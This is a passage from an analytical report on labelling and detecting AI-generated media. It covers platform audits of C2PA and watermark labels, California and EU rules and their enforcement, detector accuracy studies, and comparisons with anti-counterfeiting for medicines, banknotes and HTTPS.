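IPTC recommends that every generator write both kinds of mark. By the same arithmetic, LinkedIn and Pinterest would have labelled everything in the test, without changing their software, if every generator had done so. This gives some support to Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, who says platforms have the talent to implement C2PA and need only the will. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, was more cautious after the first audit, and asked companies to say exactly what was blocking them if the problem was technical. Technical difficulty may be part of the problem, especially where signed records are complex,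 but Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee and still did not seem to be adding C2PA records to its own generator's output.

Both audits tested platforms under favourable conditions. The journalist posted files from companies that had promised to mark them, and was not trying to deceive anyone. Someone spreading a deepfake could strip the record first or choose a generator that adds none, so the share of deceptive AI media that gets a label is probably lower than the audits found. The audits also posted only AI media, so they did not measure how often platforms label genuine photographs as AI.

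### Where the marks drop out

In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that it carried a signed record naming OpenAI, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). All eight stripped the record. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, which read "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI, and appeared only when a viewer opened the description.

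A test of one clip can't give a rate for each platform, but it shows that marks can be lost at several points. Some were missing from the start, because the version of Sora for software developers added neither a signed record nor a visible logo. Customers on the most expensive plan could download some videos without the logo, and other websites offered to remove it.

The record can also disappear at upload. A platform can read the record and put a label beside the video, but still delete the record from the copy it publishes. When someone downloads that copy and posts it elsewhere, the label doesn't go with it and the next platform has no record to read. Indicator found that even the device used for uploading affected whether a file received a label.

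Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. He expected more of them to display it in the coming months, and the March results partly support his prediction.

From January 2027, California's rules will cover all the steps after generation. The final text of the law, also on CalMatters, requires large platforms to detect provenance data, show whether it identifies a file as AI-made or as a camera recording, and let users inspect it. As far as technically feasible, platforms must not knowingly strip the data from anything users upload or download. The rules cover social networks, file-sharing sites, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users, but apply only to data in a format that follows or works with a widely adopted standard. They might well not cover a watermark that only its maker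 can read.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require platforms to read the marks in AI-generated files, although a platform that runs its own AI generator has the duties of a provider. The EU rules could therefore lead to many marked files being posted on platforms without the marks being checked.

### Mark readers that miss their own images

If a platform shows no label, a viewer can still submit the file to the AI generator's own tool for reading its marks, if one exists. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS surveyed these tools. They chose 13 providers that web-traffic estimates put above a million monthly users, which brought them under the Californian Act as it then stood. The providers included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney, TikTok and several makers of AI voices, music and avatars.

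Seven of the 13 did not appear to have a dedicated public reader, which seemed to break the law. Only one of the six available readers recognised every image from its own company's generator. The census involved 243 tests.

These cases are easier than those in the previous section, where researchers attacked or forged the marks. Here the detector only had to recognise its own company's images. When it fails at that, "nothing found" is weak evidence even about whether an image came from that company.

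The census came only weeks after the law took effect, and some providers may have complied since. SB 1000 also made compliance easier by letting a provider send users to another organisation's reader, if that reader can read the provider's marks and meets the Act's other conditions. The amended Act lets providers limit access to prevent misuse, which partly addresses the worry that attackers will practise on a public reader.

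Having many readers is also inconvenient, because a fact-checker who doesn't know where a suspicious picture came from must upload it to each company's tool in turn. The EU code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to fix this, either by routing queries between readers through a common standard or by putting a public signpost in each file that shows which reader to use. If the signpost were only metadata, anyone could remove it.

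### What a missing label tells viewers

SB 1000 removed a requirement that providers offer users a visible label for AI content, partly because the bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, was concerned that visible labels "create a binary signal implying that unlabeled content is authentic", whether or not it is.

The audit figures show how misleading a missing label could be. Suppose that one post in five on a platform is AI-made, and that the platform never labels a genuine post by mistake. If it labels AI posts at Instagram's March rate, 18% of its unlabelled posts are still AI-made. At the rate of LinkedIn and Pinterest, the figure is 8%. A viewer could therefore learn almost nothing from a missing label on Instagram, and one who took it as a sign of authenticity would be worse off than one who ignored labels.

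There is little evidence on what viewers conclude about unlabelled media when other items carry labels. Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake, according to The Washington Post. That finding supports labelling AI content, but it does not show how people judge content without a label. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist at Bauhaus University in Weimar, told Indicator that inconsistent and incomplete labelling may have unexpected consequences for trust online.

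Google has warned of the opposite problem. Massin, who heads its dealings with EU institutions, wrote that too many overlapping labels and legal notices would make it harder for people to get clear context. The worry is reasonable, though Google has an interest in fewer labels because it would have to apply many of them. The EU has tried to limit the clutter by designing an optional common icon for deployers, in three variants.

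Dropping the visible label requirement has left a three-month gap in California, during which the Act does not require anyone to show viewers a label. Since 30 September, providers have had to add only hidden marks, and large platforms do not have to show those marks until January.

### Enforcers and penalties

Three kinds of authority enforce Article 50, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. Of the remaining systems, the European Data Protection Supervisor supervises those that EU institutions use, and national authorities supervise the others. Anyone can file a complaint with the AI Office about a provider it supervises.

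Fines for companies can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) adds that authorities will consider proportionality for smaller firms. As with medicine scanning, national enforcement will depend on whether governments appoint and fund competent authorities.

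In California the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue for $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately. Private citizens cannot sue (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). If a court counted one violation a day, a company that broke the rules for a whole year would owe about $1.8 million. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million. California's total would be far higher if courts counted violations differently, for example by treating each unmarked file as one. At one violation a day, the penalty is small for the largest AI companies but serious for a small developer, whom the Act now also covers.

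The EU's deadline for existing systems passed on 2 December 2026, too recently for any audit to show its effect. China has a longer record, with rules dating from 2025. That November, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the operators of a batch of mobile apps, ordered corrections, and removed apps from stores or shut them down, according to MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025). In February 2026, the authorities announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). By early May, they had removed more than 98,000 accounts, according to a summary on an incident monitor, OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026).

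Those totals come from the regulator and, like customs seizures, can rise just because inspections increase. The February campaign also covered fabricated stories, false incidents and the impersonation of public figures, so many of the accounts had done more than leave out a label. A related campaign against misleading short videos penalised over 68,000 accounts between January and May (Yicai Global, 2026), and some accounts may appear in more than one total.

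In April 2026 China's cyberspace regulator found that three ByteDance products, the video editor Jianying, the app Maoxiang and the AI image and video site Jimeng, had not implemented the required identification measures, according to Reuters' *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026). It ordered the company to comply and penalised the people responsible, without giving details. ByteDance is one of China's largest technology companies and could afford to add labels, yet it was still breaking the rules five months after the regulator had started removing other companies' apps.

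## How well does detection work without marks?

Many AI images and videos reach viewers without a mark that anyone can read, so a checker can examine only the picture or sound itself. Detectors do much worse on media from real platforms than in laboratory tests. In a large 2026 test on circulating images, the best tool caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of genuine photographs, while most purpose-built detectors caught under 40% of the fakes. In another 2026 test, published video detectors did little better than guessing. Text detectors do far better, as long as nobody tries to disguise the text.

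### How a detector learns

A developer builds a detector by training a neural network on a large set of labelled files, so that it gives AI-made files high scores and genuine ones low scores. The developer then chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every file that scores above it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more AI-made files through.

The traces the network learns are often invisible to people. Many image generators enlarge a small grid of numbers into a full picture, which leaves faint regular patterns. Video detectors look for similar patterns in single frames, and some also look for odd changes between frames. Many recent speech generators rebuild sound with a neural codec, software that turns speech into a short code and back again, and the rebuilding also leaves traces. Some text detectors measure how predictable the words are.

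A new generator may leave different traces from earlier ones. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) report in *VendorBench-100* that older face generators, current image generators and face-swapping tools each have their own statistical fingerprint, so a detector trained on one kind can fail on another.

When a website compresses an image, it discards fine detail first, including many of the traces that detectors rely on. Compression can also mislead a detector during training. If most of the genuine photographs in the training set are compressed and the AI images are not, the network may learn to recognise compression instead of AI. It will then score well in laboratory tests but badly elsewhere.

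Audio detectors have a similar weakness. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that ordinary compression such as MP3 lowers their accuracy moderately and neural codecs lower it severely. The most fragile detectors had been trained on real recordings run through a codec as their examples of "fake" speech. They had learned to detect the codec, so they failed on genuine speech that had also passed through it.

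### Images from real platforms

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of detectors on files that people had actually shared. It used 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social media and a free checking service had flagged as possibly fake. Open-source detectors with near-perfect scores on academic test sets performed close to chance. The best commercial tools judged 82% of images, 89% of audio and 78% of video correctly. The researchers estimated that trained human analysts would get at least 90% right.

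Later tests use newer fakes. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many as evidence for claims about public events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They ran 24 detectors on both sets. Ten conventional image detectors caught between 16% and 38% of the fakes and wrongly flagged between 1.7% and 26% of the genuine photographs. One of the ten had an average accuracy of 95% on eight earlier test sets, with fakes and genuine photographs weighted equally, but scored 61% on this one.

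General-purpose AI models that can read images did better, although they weren't built for this task. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash did best, with a 60% catch rate. Part of this success came from clues around the picture. When Yu and colleagues cropped posts to leave only the image, the models' average catch rate on those posts fell by 13 percentage points. In one case, GPT-5.6 rejected a picture because of the visible watermark of OpenAI's video app, then accepted it once the crop removed the watermark.

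These models can also draw on knowledge of events. Kimi-K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign in flames partly because the real sign had survived the fire. This is a sensible check, but it works only for well-known events. Some models may also have been trained on these fakes or on articles debunking them. The 60% could therefore be too high for new fakes.

Small edits were the hardest to catch. In one case, someone in China had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 detectors both accepted the original and flagged the edited version. In 17 of 20 such pairs, most detectors accepted both pictures.

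The evidence on paid services is thinner. Deshmukh and colleagues tested 36 tools, five of them commercial, on 100 deliberately difficult images. The commercial services typically did best. But only 21 of the images were genuine, so one mistake on a genuine image changes a tool's false alarm rate by almost five percentage points. A tool that called every image fake would have been 79% accurate, which is a good reason to distrust accuracy figures given without a false alarm rate.

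### Video and sound

Detectors do worse on video. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven published detectors on 1,830 genuine clips of wars, disasters and similar events, and on 16,056 fakes that nine generators made, each starting from the first frame of a genuine clip. Each detector's threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of genuine clips. On average the detectors caught between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator, while flagging 5% of clips at random would have caught about 5% of them.

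Two AI models trained specifically to spot generated video did better at first. On average they caught 70.5% of clips generated from text alone but 42.7% of those that started from a real frame, so a forger benefits from starting with a real photograph. But when the researchers simulated the effects of reposting a video, the average catch rate fell from 46.0% to 1.4%.

False alarms are common too. *CivicBench* (2026) tested detectors on genuine political footage from sources including the White House, the US Senate and the Kremlin. Using their thresholds from training, the published detectors flagged between 10.6% and 37.0% of the genuine clips.

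Commercial video tools probably do better than these research models. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested detectors on political deepfakes from social media and found that paid tools outperformed free ones. But simple manipulations could defeat all of them, especially with video.

Results for audio detection conflict. The New York Times ran more than 1,000 tests of detection tools (Thompson, 2026, *Do tools that claim to detect AI fakes work?*). Seven of the tools and chatbots could spot fake audio, and some still could after it was heavily altered, according to a reprint in the Oman Observer. But *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) reports that a leading commercial detector's error rate rose from below 0.1% on clean recordings to 15.14% on distorted Mandarin speech. Chandra and colleagues found that background music, which forgers often add, raised the share of fakes that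 detectors missed by 26 percentage points.

Their 89% for the best commercial audio tool is probably too high, because some of the labels used to score it were based partly on the detectors' own results. When they could not trace a recording's source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

### Can people tell?

People do better than chance at telling most AI images from real ones, but much worse on the best fakes. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz and found that 62% were correct. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly identified 76% of AI images and 74% of real photographs. *We are not able to identify AI-generated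 images* (Pavão, 2025) tested 165 people on deliberately difficult portraits, and they averaged 54%.

The choice of images explains much of this spread. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), 136 people without forensic training spotted 93% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus, one of six generators, but only 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. The slowest answers were the least accurate, so looking for longer did not seem to help, though people may have spent more time on the hardest pictures.

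People also raise many false alarms. Tan's participants judged 35.8% of genuine photographs to be fake. How well people detect fakes depends on the generator, for video as well as images. Reviewers in the study by Liang and colleagues recognised 68.6% of the fake clips from open-source generators, but only 52.9% of those from closed-source ones.

### What a flag is worth on a platform

The first two columns of figures below come from Yu and colleagues. The last two use the false-alarm formula from the opening section to show what share of flags would be right if 1% or 20% of the images on a platform were AI-made.

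| Detector | Fakes caught | False alarm rate | Flags that are right, 1% AI | Flags that are right, 20% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60% | 1.6% | 28% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 1.7% | 19% | 85% |
| B-Free (conventional detector) | 36% | 3.1% | 10% | 74% |
| FakeVLM (AI model trained to spot fakes) | 67% | 49.5% | 1% | 25% |

FakeVLM caught the most fakes but would be the worst choice because it flagged half of the genuine photographs. Even with Gemini, if 1% of a million images were AI-made, a platform would correctly label about 6,000 AI images and wrongly label about 15,500 genuine ones. If 20% were AI-made, nine flags in ten would be right, but Gemini would still miss 80,000 AI images. A platform might reasonably use such a detector to choose posts for a person to review, but the detector would need a much lower false alarm rate before it could label posts automatically.

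The calculation is rough. Gemini's rate comes from ten wrongly flagged photographs out of 638, and the photographs mostly showed news and public events, so the rate for holiday pictures could be different.

### What a flag is worth in court

Tan and colleagues built their test around small disputes, such as insurance claims and refunds. They took 200 genuine photographs of things like dented cars, spoiled food and receipts, and had six generators make imitations of each. Four general-purpose AI models judged the same images that people did. The models made no false alarms in 800 decisions on genuine photographs, but they caught only 32% to 58% of the fakes.

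Suppose a small-claims court receives 1,000 photographs and 50 are fake (the 5% is a guess). A lay judge with the participants' error rates would catch about 33 fakes and wrongly reject about 340 genuine photographs, so fewer than one in ten of the rejected photographs would be fake. The judge would do worse on receipts, since participants rejected 51% of the genuine ones.

The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, would catch about 29 of the 50. It raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 200 genuine photographs, because all four models judged the same ones. A model that wrongly flags 1.5% of genuine photographs would make no mistakes on a set of 200 about one time in twenty. If Gemini-3-Flash had that false alarm rate, it would wrongly flag 14 of the court's genuine photographs, and two thirds of its flags would be right. A flag from this model is therefore fairly strong evidence, though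 a court would want more before finding that someone had faked a photograph.

A pass is much weaker evidence. About 2% of the photographs the model accepted would be fake, compared with 5% of the original 1,000. If every forger had used Gemini-3-Pro-Image, whose pictures the model caught only 14% of the time, 4.3% of the accepted photographs would be fake. A court that treated a pass as proof of authenticity would make the same mistake as a viewer who trusts a post because it has no label.

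Participants who said they were more confident were right more often, but all four models were less accurate when their confidence scores were higher. Tan and colleagues recommend combining trained reviewers, AI models and signed records, partly because people and models made largely unrelated mistakes. The combination should catch more fakes, but if either a person or a model could reject a photograph, it would also repeat all of the person's false alarms.

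### Why text is different

Text is harder to watermark than images, but unmarked AI text is easier to detect than unmarked AI images. Copying a passage keeps every word, whereas uploading a photograph usually discards some detail.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three commercial detectors as available in June 2026. It used 495 passages of about 500 words by established authors, all from before 2022, and two sets of 297 AI passages. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. When a model wrote from a simple prompt, the detectors missed at most two of the 297 passages. When the model first read five passages by an author and imitated the style, the detectors missed between 10% and 18%.

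Zero false alarms in 495 passages is a good result, but it is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse about 60 students. The passages came from only 99 authors, all experienced writers, so the rate for students could well be higher.

Engineers at the University of Florida reached a much harsher conclusion, according to the university's *Watching the detectors* (2026). They took about 6,000 papers submitted to security conferences before ChatGPT existed, had AI models write their own versions, and ran both sets through five popular commercial detectors. False alarm rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%, and the share of AI text the detectors missed ranged from 0.3% to 99.6%. The engineers called the tools "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts".

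The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The Florida ranges include the worst of five detectors. Two of the five did well on ordinary AI text, as did all three detectors in Epoch AI's test. When the Florida team asked the AI model for more complex vocabulary, the detectors became much less reliable. Imitating a style also got AI text past the detectors in Epoch AI's test, most often in scientific writing, where they missed 24% to 29% of passages, compared with 1% to 5% in fiction. The Florida test used only scientific papers.

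The studies also had different aims. Epoch AI measured how often detectors are right by default, while the Florida team asked whether anyone should decide a researcher's career with a tool that a change of vocabulary can defeat. Both answers seem right. An editor could rely on the better tools to screen submissions from people who don't try to hide their use of AI, but someone judging a misconduct case could not, because a cheat who expects a check will probably disguise the text.

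Neither test covers the most common difficulty, text that a person wrote with some help from AI. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 14.9% of the original texts collected from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Nobody knows how many of those flags were false alarms, because some of the writers may have used AI.

### Retraining and evasion

Detectors improve when developers retrain them on recent fakes. Chandra and colleagues trained open-source detectors on part of their collection and tested them on the rest. The best reached 86% on audio and 75% on video, both three percentage points behind the best commercial tools. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) got a simple open detector to 81% on the collection's images, against 82% for the best commercial one, mostly by choosing better training settings (*Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild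 Deepfake Detection*). The commercial advantage may therefore come largely from better training data.

But a developer needs examples from a new generator before retraining on it. In 2024 the American broadcaster NPR tested a detector from the company AI or Not on fake audio clips. After NPR told the company which generator had made the clips, it released an updated version that performed better, according to Michigan Public (2024). Forgers are unlikely to disclose which generator they used.

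Anyone can also test a fake against a public detector, change it, and try again. Suppose a detector catches 60% of fakes, and a forger makes five versions of one picture. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one version would pass is 92%. Real versions resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower, but the forger can keep trying. For text, companies sell "humanizers" that rewrite AI prose to get past detectors. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that a humanizer could help AI text get past GPTZero and Originality.ai, but that Pangram still caught nearly all of it. They expect detectors and evasion tools to keep adapting to each other.

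Keeping a detector private probably keeps it useful for longer, because forgers who can't test against it have to guess whether a file will pass. Central banks similarly keep some banknote features secret. Nvidia offers its general video detector to broadcasters, news agencies and content moderators but gives the public only a demo, according to EBU Spotlight (2026), which had mixed results with the demo. A leaked copy, or a demo that allowed extensive testing, would end the advantage of secrecy.

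The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check a private detector either. Vendors do not disclose their thresholds, and many of their accuracy claims rest on private data. Chandra and colleagues could not say which company's tool got which score because their contracts forbade it. A newsroom choosing a service from their results would know that a commercial tool got 82% of images right, but not which one.

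Blind testing by an independent auditor would solve part of this. The vendors in that 2024 test never saw the files beforehand, and the researchers later shared the collection only with people who could show that they worked on detection or at research institutions, to keep forgers from practising on it. Jabarian and Imas propose routine audits with published results, like bank stress tests. An auditor could report false alarms and misses for each named tool without giving forgers access to it. The audits would have to be frequent, since a score may stop being accurate when the next generator comes out.

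## Where does the comparison with goods and banknotes break down?

Marks and detectors for AI media are too new to have a long record of their own, which is why the older systems are tempting evidence. Using them this way is an argument by analogy:

1. Earlier authentication systems show certain patterns.
2. AI media resembles goods and money in the respects that caused those patterns.
3. So the patterns should recur with AI media.

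The evidence for the first premise is better for some patterns than for others.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People skip checks even after nearly every firm has joined | Checking takes time, and most alerts are false | Good: Europe's unscanned medicine packs became rarer as false alerts did |
| A missing mark exposes an illegal item | The law requires a mark on every legal item | Good for cigarettes |
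| Fakers copy marks or sell where nobody checks | Copying is cheap, and other channels stay open | Good for copying, weak for displacement |
| Full use takes about a decade | Thousands of firms have to change | Good for Europe and the United States, though Turkey was much faster |

The second premise is more doubtful. AI media differs from goods and banknotes in at least nine ways. Five of these weaken the comparison, and the other four make marking media look easier than marking medicines.

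### Free copies and no licensed makers

A second medicine box with the same serial number is suspicious because the manufacturer made only one, but a second copy of a photograph is not a sign of forgery. Media therefore has no equivalent of decommissioning, the step that exposed the fake Ozempic pens, and the European results on scanning provide little evidence about duplicates online.

A signed record resists copying onto a fake better than a serial number does, as long as the reader has the exact file. A forger can print a genuine serial number on any box, but a signature taken from one photograph fails on another because the hash does not match. Google's Pixel 10 phone comes close to serialization by using each certificate to sign exactly one picture (Lynch and Hanna, 2025, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*). If two different pictures carried the same certificate,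 one of them would be suspect, but someone would have to keep a register of used certificates to notice. A forger who could obtain a fresh certificate for each fake would still avoid detection this way.

Media also has no licensed chain of makers and sellers. Gilead could recognise forged sales histories because it had a list of its authorised distributors, but anyone may lawfully take a photograph or generate a picture. The advice to buy only from authorised sellers, which provided much of the protection in the American medicine cases, has no general equivalent for media.

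Smaller chains can exist inside the open one. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) notes that IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers so that software can recognise their signatures. A publisher that signed everything could more easily disown an unsigned clip bearing its logo. Such arrangements help established organisations most. C2PA's own list of possible harms includes certification schemes whose requirements are too hard for newcomers to meet. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a World Privacy Forum study, reports that one camera maker planned to offer signing only to selected media outlets, through a separate licence. Refusing a drug maker a licence may protect patients, but a freelance photographer who cannot get a certificate has done nothing wrong and ends up with pictures that are harder to verify.

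### Unmarked files and viewers with nothing to lose

A customs officer can seize a cigarette pack because it has no code, but an unmarked photograph is normal and legal. Susser and colleagues argue that to deter people from deleting signed records, a checker would have to treat a missing record as suspicious, so real and AI-made files alike would need one. They doubt that media is centralised enough for this, and Unmitigated Risk calls complete adoption unachievable. This difference strengthens the earlier finding that coverage matters more than the number of companies that have joined. It also means that media lacks the legal pressure that produced near-complete coverage for medicines and cigarettes.

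Partial coverage can also harm honest people. Kaye and Dixon explain that when unrecognised software processes a file, C2PA's design treats that step as a break in the file's history, which may signal an untrusted change. A photographer who used an ordinary editing program could therefore look careless or dishonest. They cite a researcher who tried signed media in an election observation mission and expected warnings of "unknown" origin to confuse viewers and cause distrust.

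Lynch and Hanna cite research showing that people take unlabelled media to be real when only AI media carries a label, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Google has tried to avoid this effect with the Pixel 10, a first step towards separating media with verifiable proof of how it was made from media without it. That division is more accurate, but viewers would have to learn that "no proof" does not mean "fake", and habits from the older labels may make this harder.

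Viewers also have less reason to check. A shopkeeper who accepts a forged note bears the loss, whereas someone who shares a fake video usually loses nothing and may gain attention. Even shopkeepers rarely find it worthwhile to check notes by hand when fakes are scarce, so we should expect less checking from people with no money at stake. This strengthens the lesson from banknotes that machines have to do most of the checking. The comparison with cash holds better for recipients who do lose money or reputation, such as an insurer that pays a false claim.

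### What a mark can cost its maker

A person who films an abuse of power may need to keep the film's origin secret. Medicines don't raise this problem, because a patient may want to keep their prescriptions private but gains nothing from pills whose maker is unknown. Anti-counterfeiting systems for goods and banknotes never had to accommodate honest makers who needed to hide, so relying on them as a guide probably leads us to underestimate the drawbacks of marking nearly all media.

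WITNESS (2022), which co-chaired C2PA's task force on threats and harms, warned that human rights defenders and citizen journalists could be particularly vulnerable if signed records disclosed personal information. C2PA acknowledges this risk. Kaye and Dixon quote a C2PA scenario in which a government issues digital certificates to all its citizens and then uses them to suppress speech or persecute journalists.

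C2PA asks toolmakers to get users' consent, but Kaye and Dixon describe limits on removing details such as location. The list of edits has to stay, the record shows that details were removed, and software may be able to recover an earlier version through a watermark or fingerprint.

Leaving out a name is not enough either. If a phone signed every picture with the same key, anyone could use the signatures to match an anonymous picture with one the owner had posted under their own name. Paquin compares four ways to prevent this.

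| Method | Can viewers link a person's pictures? | Can the certificate's issuer trace a picture? | Does it fit the current standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate that people make for themselves | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| A new certificate for each picture | No | Yes | Yes |
| A signature that reveals only chosen facts about the signer | No | No | No |
| A mathematical proof that a trusted certificate signed the file, without showing the certificate | No | No | Partly, since today's mark readers cannot process it |

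Lynch and Hanna write that when a Pixel 10 requests a new certificate, Google's servers check that the request comes from a genuine app on a secure phone, but do not ask for a user account or log internet addresses. They conclude that not even Google could link a picture to its owner. Paquin's analysis supports the weaker claim that other people cannot link the pictures. An issuer can always recognise its own certificates, so protection from Google depends on Google keeping its promise not to log.

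The last two methods would answer most of the objection, and Paquin has built prototypes of both. A news agency could publish a picture with proof that someone in its network had signed it, without being able to tell who, so it could not reveal the name under legal pressure. But if the proof hides which certificate signed the picture, a mark reader cannot check whether the manufacturer has since revoked that certificate, as Nikon had to do. Engineers may find a way round this, but stronger anonymity seems likely to make stolen keys harder to deal with.

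As marking became more common, it would also become harder to stay anonymous and be believed. While most files are unsigned, an unsigned video from a witness attracts no special suspicion. If nearly every genuine file were signed, a missing record would cast doubt on honest witnesses as well as fakers, even if records were still optional.

Susser and colleagues point out that watermarks on AI-generated images and video could also serve as a surveillance tool, because these media have room for a mark that identifies the account that generated them. They suggest that surveillance could turn out to be the economic reason companies adopt watermarks. Text has too little room for a mark that reliably identifies the account.

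### What is easier with software

Software can change much faster than packaging lines. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, Chrome will stop trusting one class of certificate authority key on 15 March 2027 and show a full-page warning on affected websites. That is 102 days' notice, whereas American wholesalers had almost twelve years to start exchanging serial numbers. Decade-long delays may therefore not recur, at least where one company controls the software. But the company has to want the change. For example, an update could presumably have stopped Adobe's checking tool from accepting Nikon's revoked certificate.

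Marking also costs little per file. Susser and colleagues describe AI watermarks as easy to add, with minimal effect on quality, so AI companies face no real equivalent of the burden that fell on small American pharmacies. Susser and colleagues warn that this ease could lead legislators to adopt watermarks as a quick fix and never address the harder question of how to regulate synthetic media.

Platforms can check files automatically at upload, and one check can serve everyone who later sees the post, whereas each medicine box needs its own scan. The European finding about alert fatigue applies much less here because automatic checks do not depend on staff who can tire of alerts. False alarms still affect people who upload genuine files. Susser and colleagues recount that Meta changed its labelling policy after users complained that it had labelled retouched photographs as entirely AI-generated.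 They also warn against leaving such decisions to machines, citing the software locks that copyright owners put on digital media, which cannot judge whether an exception applies as a court can.

Finally, a few companies run many of the generators and platforms, so regulators have fewer firms to persuade than they did with medicines. This makes a slow rollout less likely, but it also gives each reluctant company more influence over the result. In Indicator's test of social networks, a third of the files went unlabelled on LinkedIn because Meta chose to write a different kind of mark. Small providers and privately run models are also outside this group of companies.

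Susser and colleagues suggest another use for this concentration. They compare watermarks to wastewater testing, which can track a disease through a town without diagnosing anyone. If the main AI companies marked their output, a platform could estimate how much of its content came from them, even if many marks were too weak to show whether a particular file was AI-generated. Few people would bother to remove marks in bulk just to distort a statistic. However, platforms would have to choose to make the estimate, and it would miss content from companies that add no marks.

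### HTTPS, a closer precedent

Websites went through a similar change more recently. HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, which stops outsiders from reading or altering pages on the way. The website identifies itself with a certificate from a certificate authority, much as a C2PA camera does. Paquin expects that platforms could come to favour media with a verified origin, as trust on the web shifted towards HTTPS.

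HTTPS spread quickly and then stalled. It covered 30–45% of page loads in Google's Chrome browser in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020 (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025, *HTTPS by default*). On desktop computers it had passed half by November 2016 (Chromium Blog, 2016). In the Firefox browser, the worldwide share is lower. It rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years and has not grown since, according to the Internet Security Research Group (2025), the non-profit that runs the certificate authority Let's Encrypt. In the United States the Firefox figure is close to 95%.

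Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic in Chrome goes to private sites, such as pages on a company's internal network, for which certificates are hard to obtain. Excluding those sites raises the encrypted share on Linux from 84% to nearly 97%.

Free, automated certificates from Let's Encrypt and browsers' "Not Secure" labels on unencrypted pages seem to have driven the rise. Let's Encrypt began issuing certificates in September 2015 and had issued a billion by 2020. There was no comparison group, so nobody can say how much the certificates and the labels each contributed. Aas (2025), in *A Note from our Executive Director*, claims a leading role for Let's Encrypt but not all the credit.

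Chrome introduced its strongest warning last. Since October 2026 it has asked all users for permission before opening an unencrypted connection to a public site, according to DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*. They explain that while unencrypted pages were common, Chrome only labelled them, even though users often overlooked the label, because a stronger warning would have disrupted browsing. When Google tested the new warning, the median user saw fewer than one a week, Thompson and colleagues report. Austria likewise made its medicine alarm binding only after false alerts had become rare. HTTPS took about five years to become nearly universal in Chrome, and strict warnings came after eleven years, which is close to the timetable for medicines.

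In several ways, HTTPS is a closer comparison for media marking than medicines are. Anyone could publish a website, unencrypted pages were normal and legal, and a few browser makers controlled the checks. The spread of HTTPS is good evidence that a voluntary mark can become normal within a few years, which weakens the objection that marks become common only when the law requires them.

The comparison with website certificates also fails in other ways. A browser connects to a website and can check its certificate on every visit, while a photograph usually reaches viewers through platforms that may strip its record of origin. A website's owner can protect all its old pages with a new certificate, but a camera can't retroactively sign a photograph taken in 2010. Browser warnings could drive visitors away from a website without a certificate, while most people who post photographs lose little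 if the record is missing.

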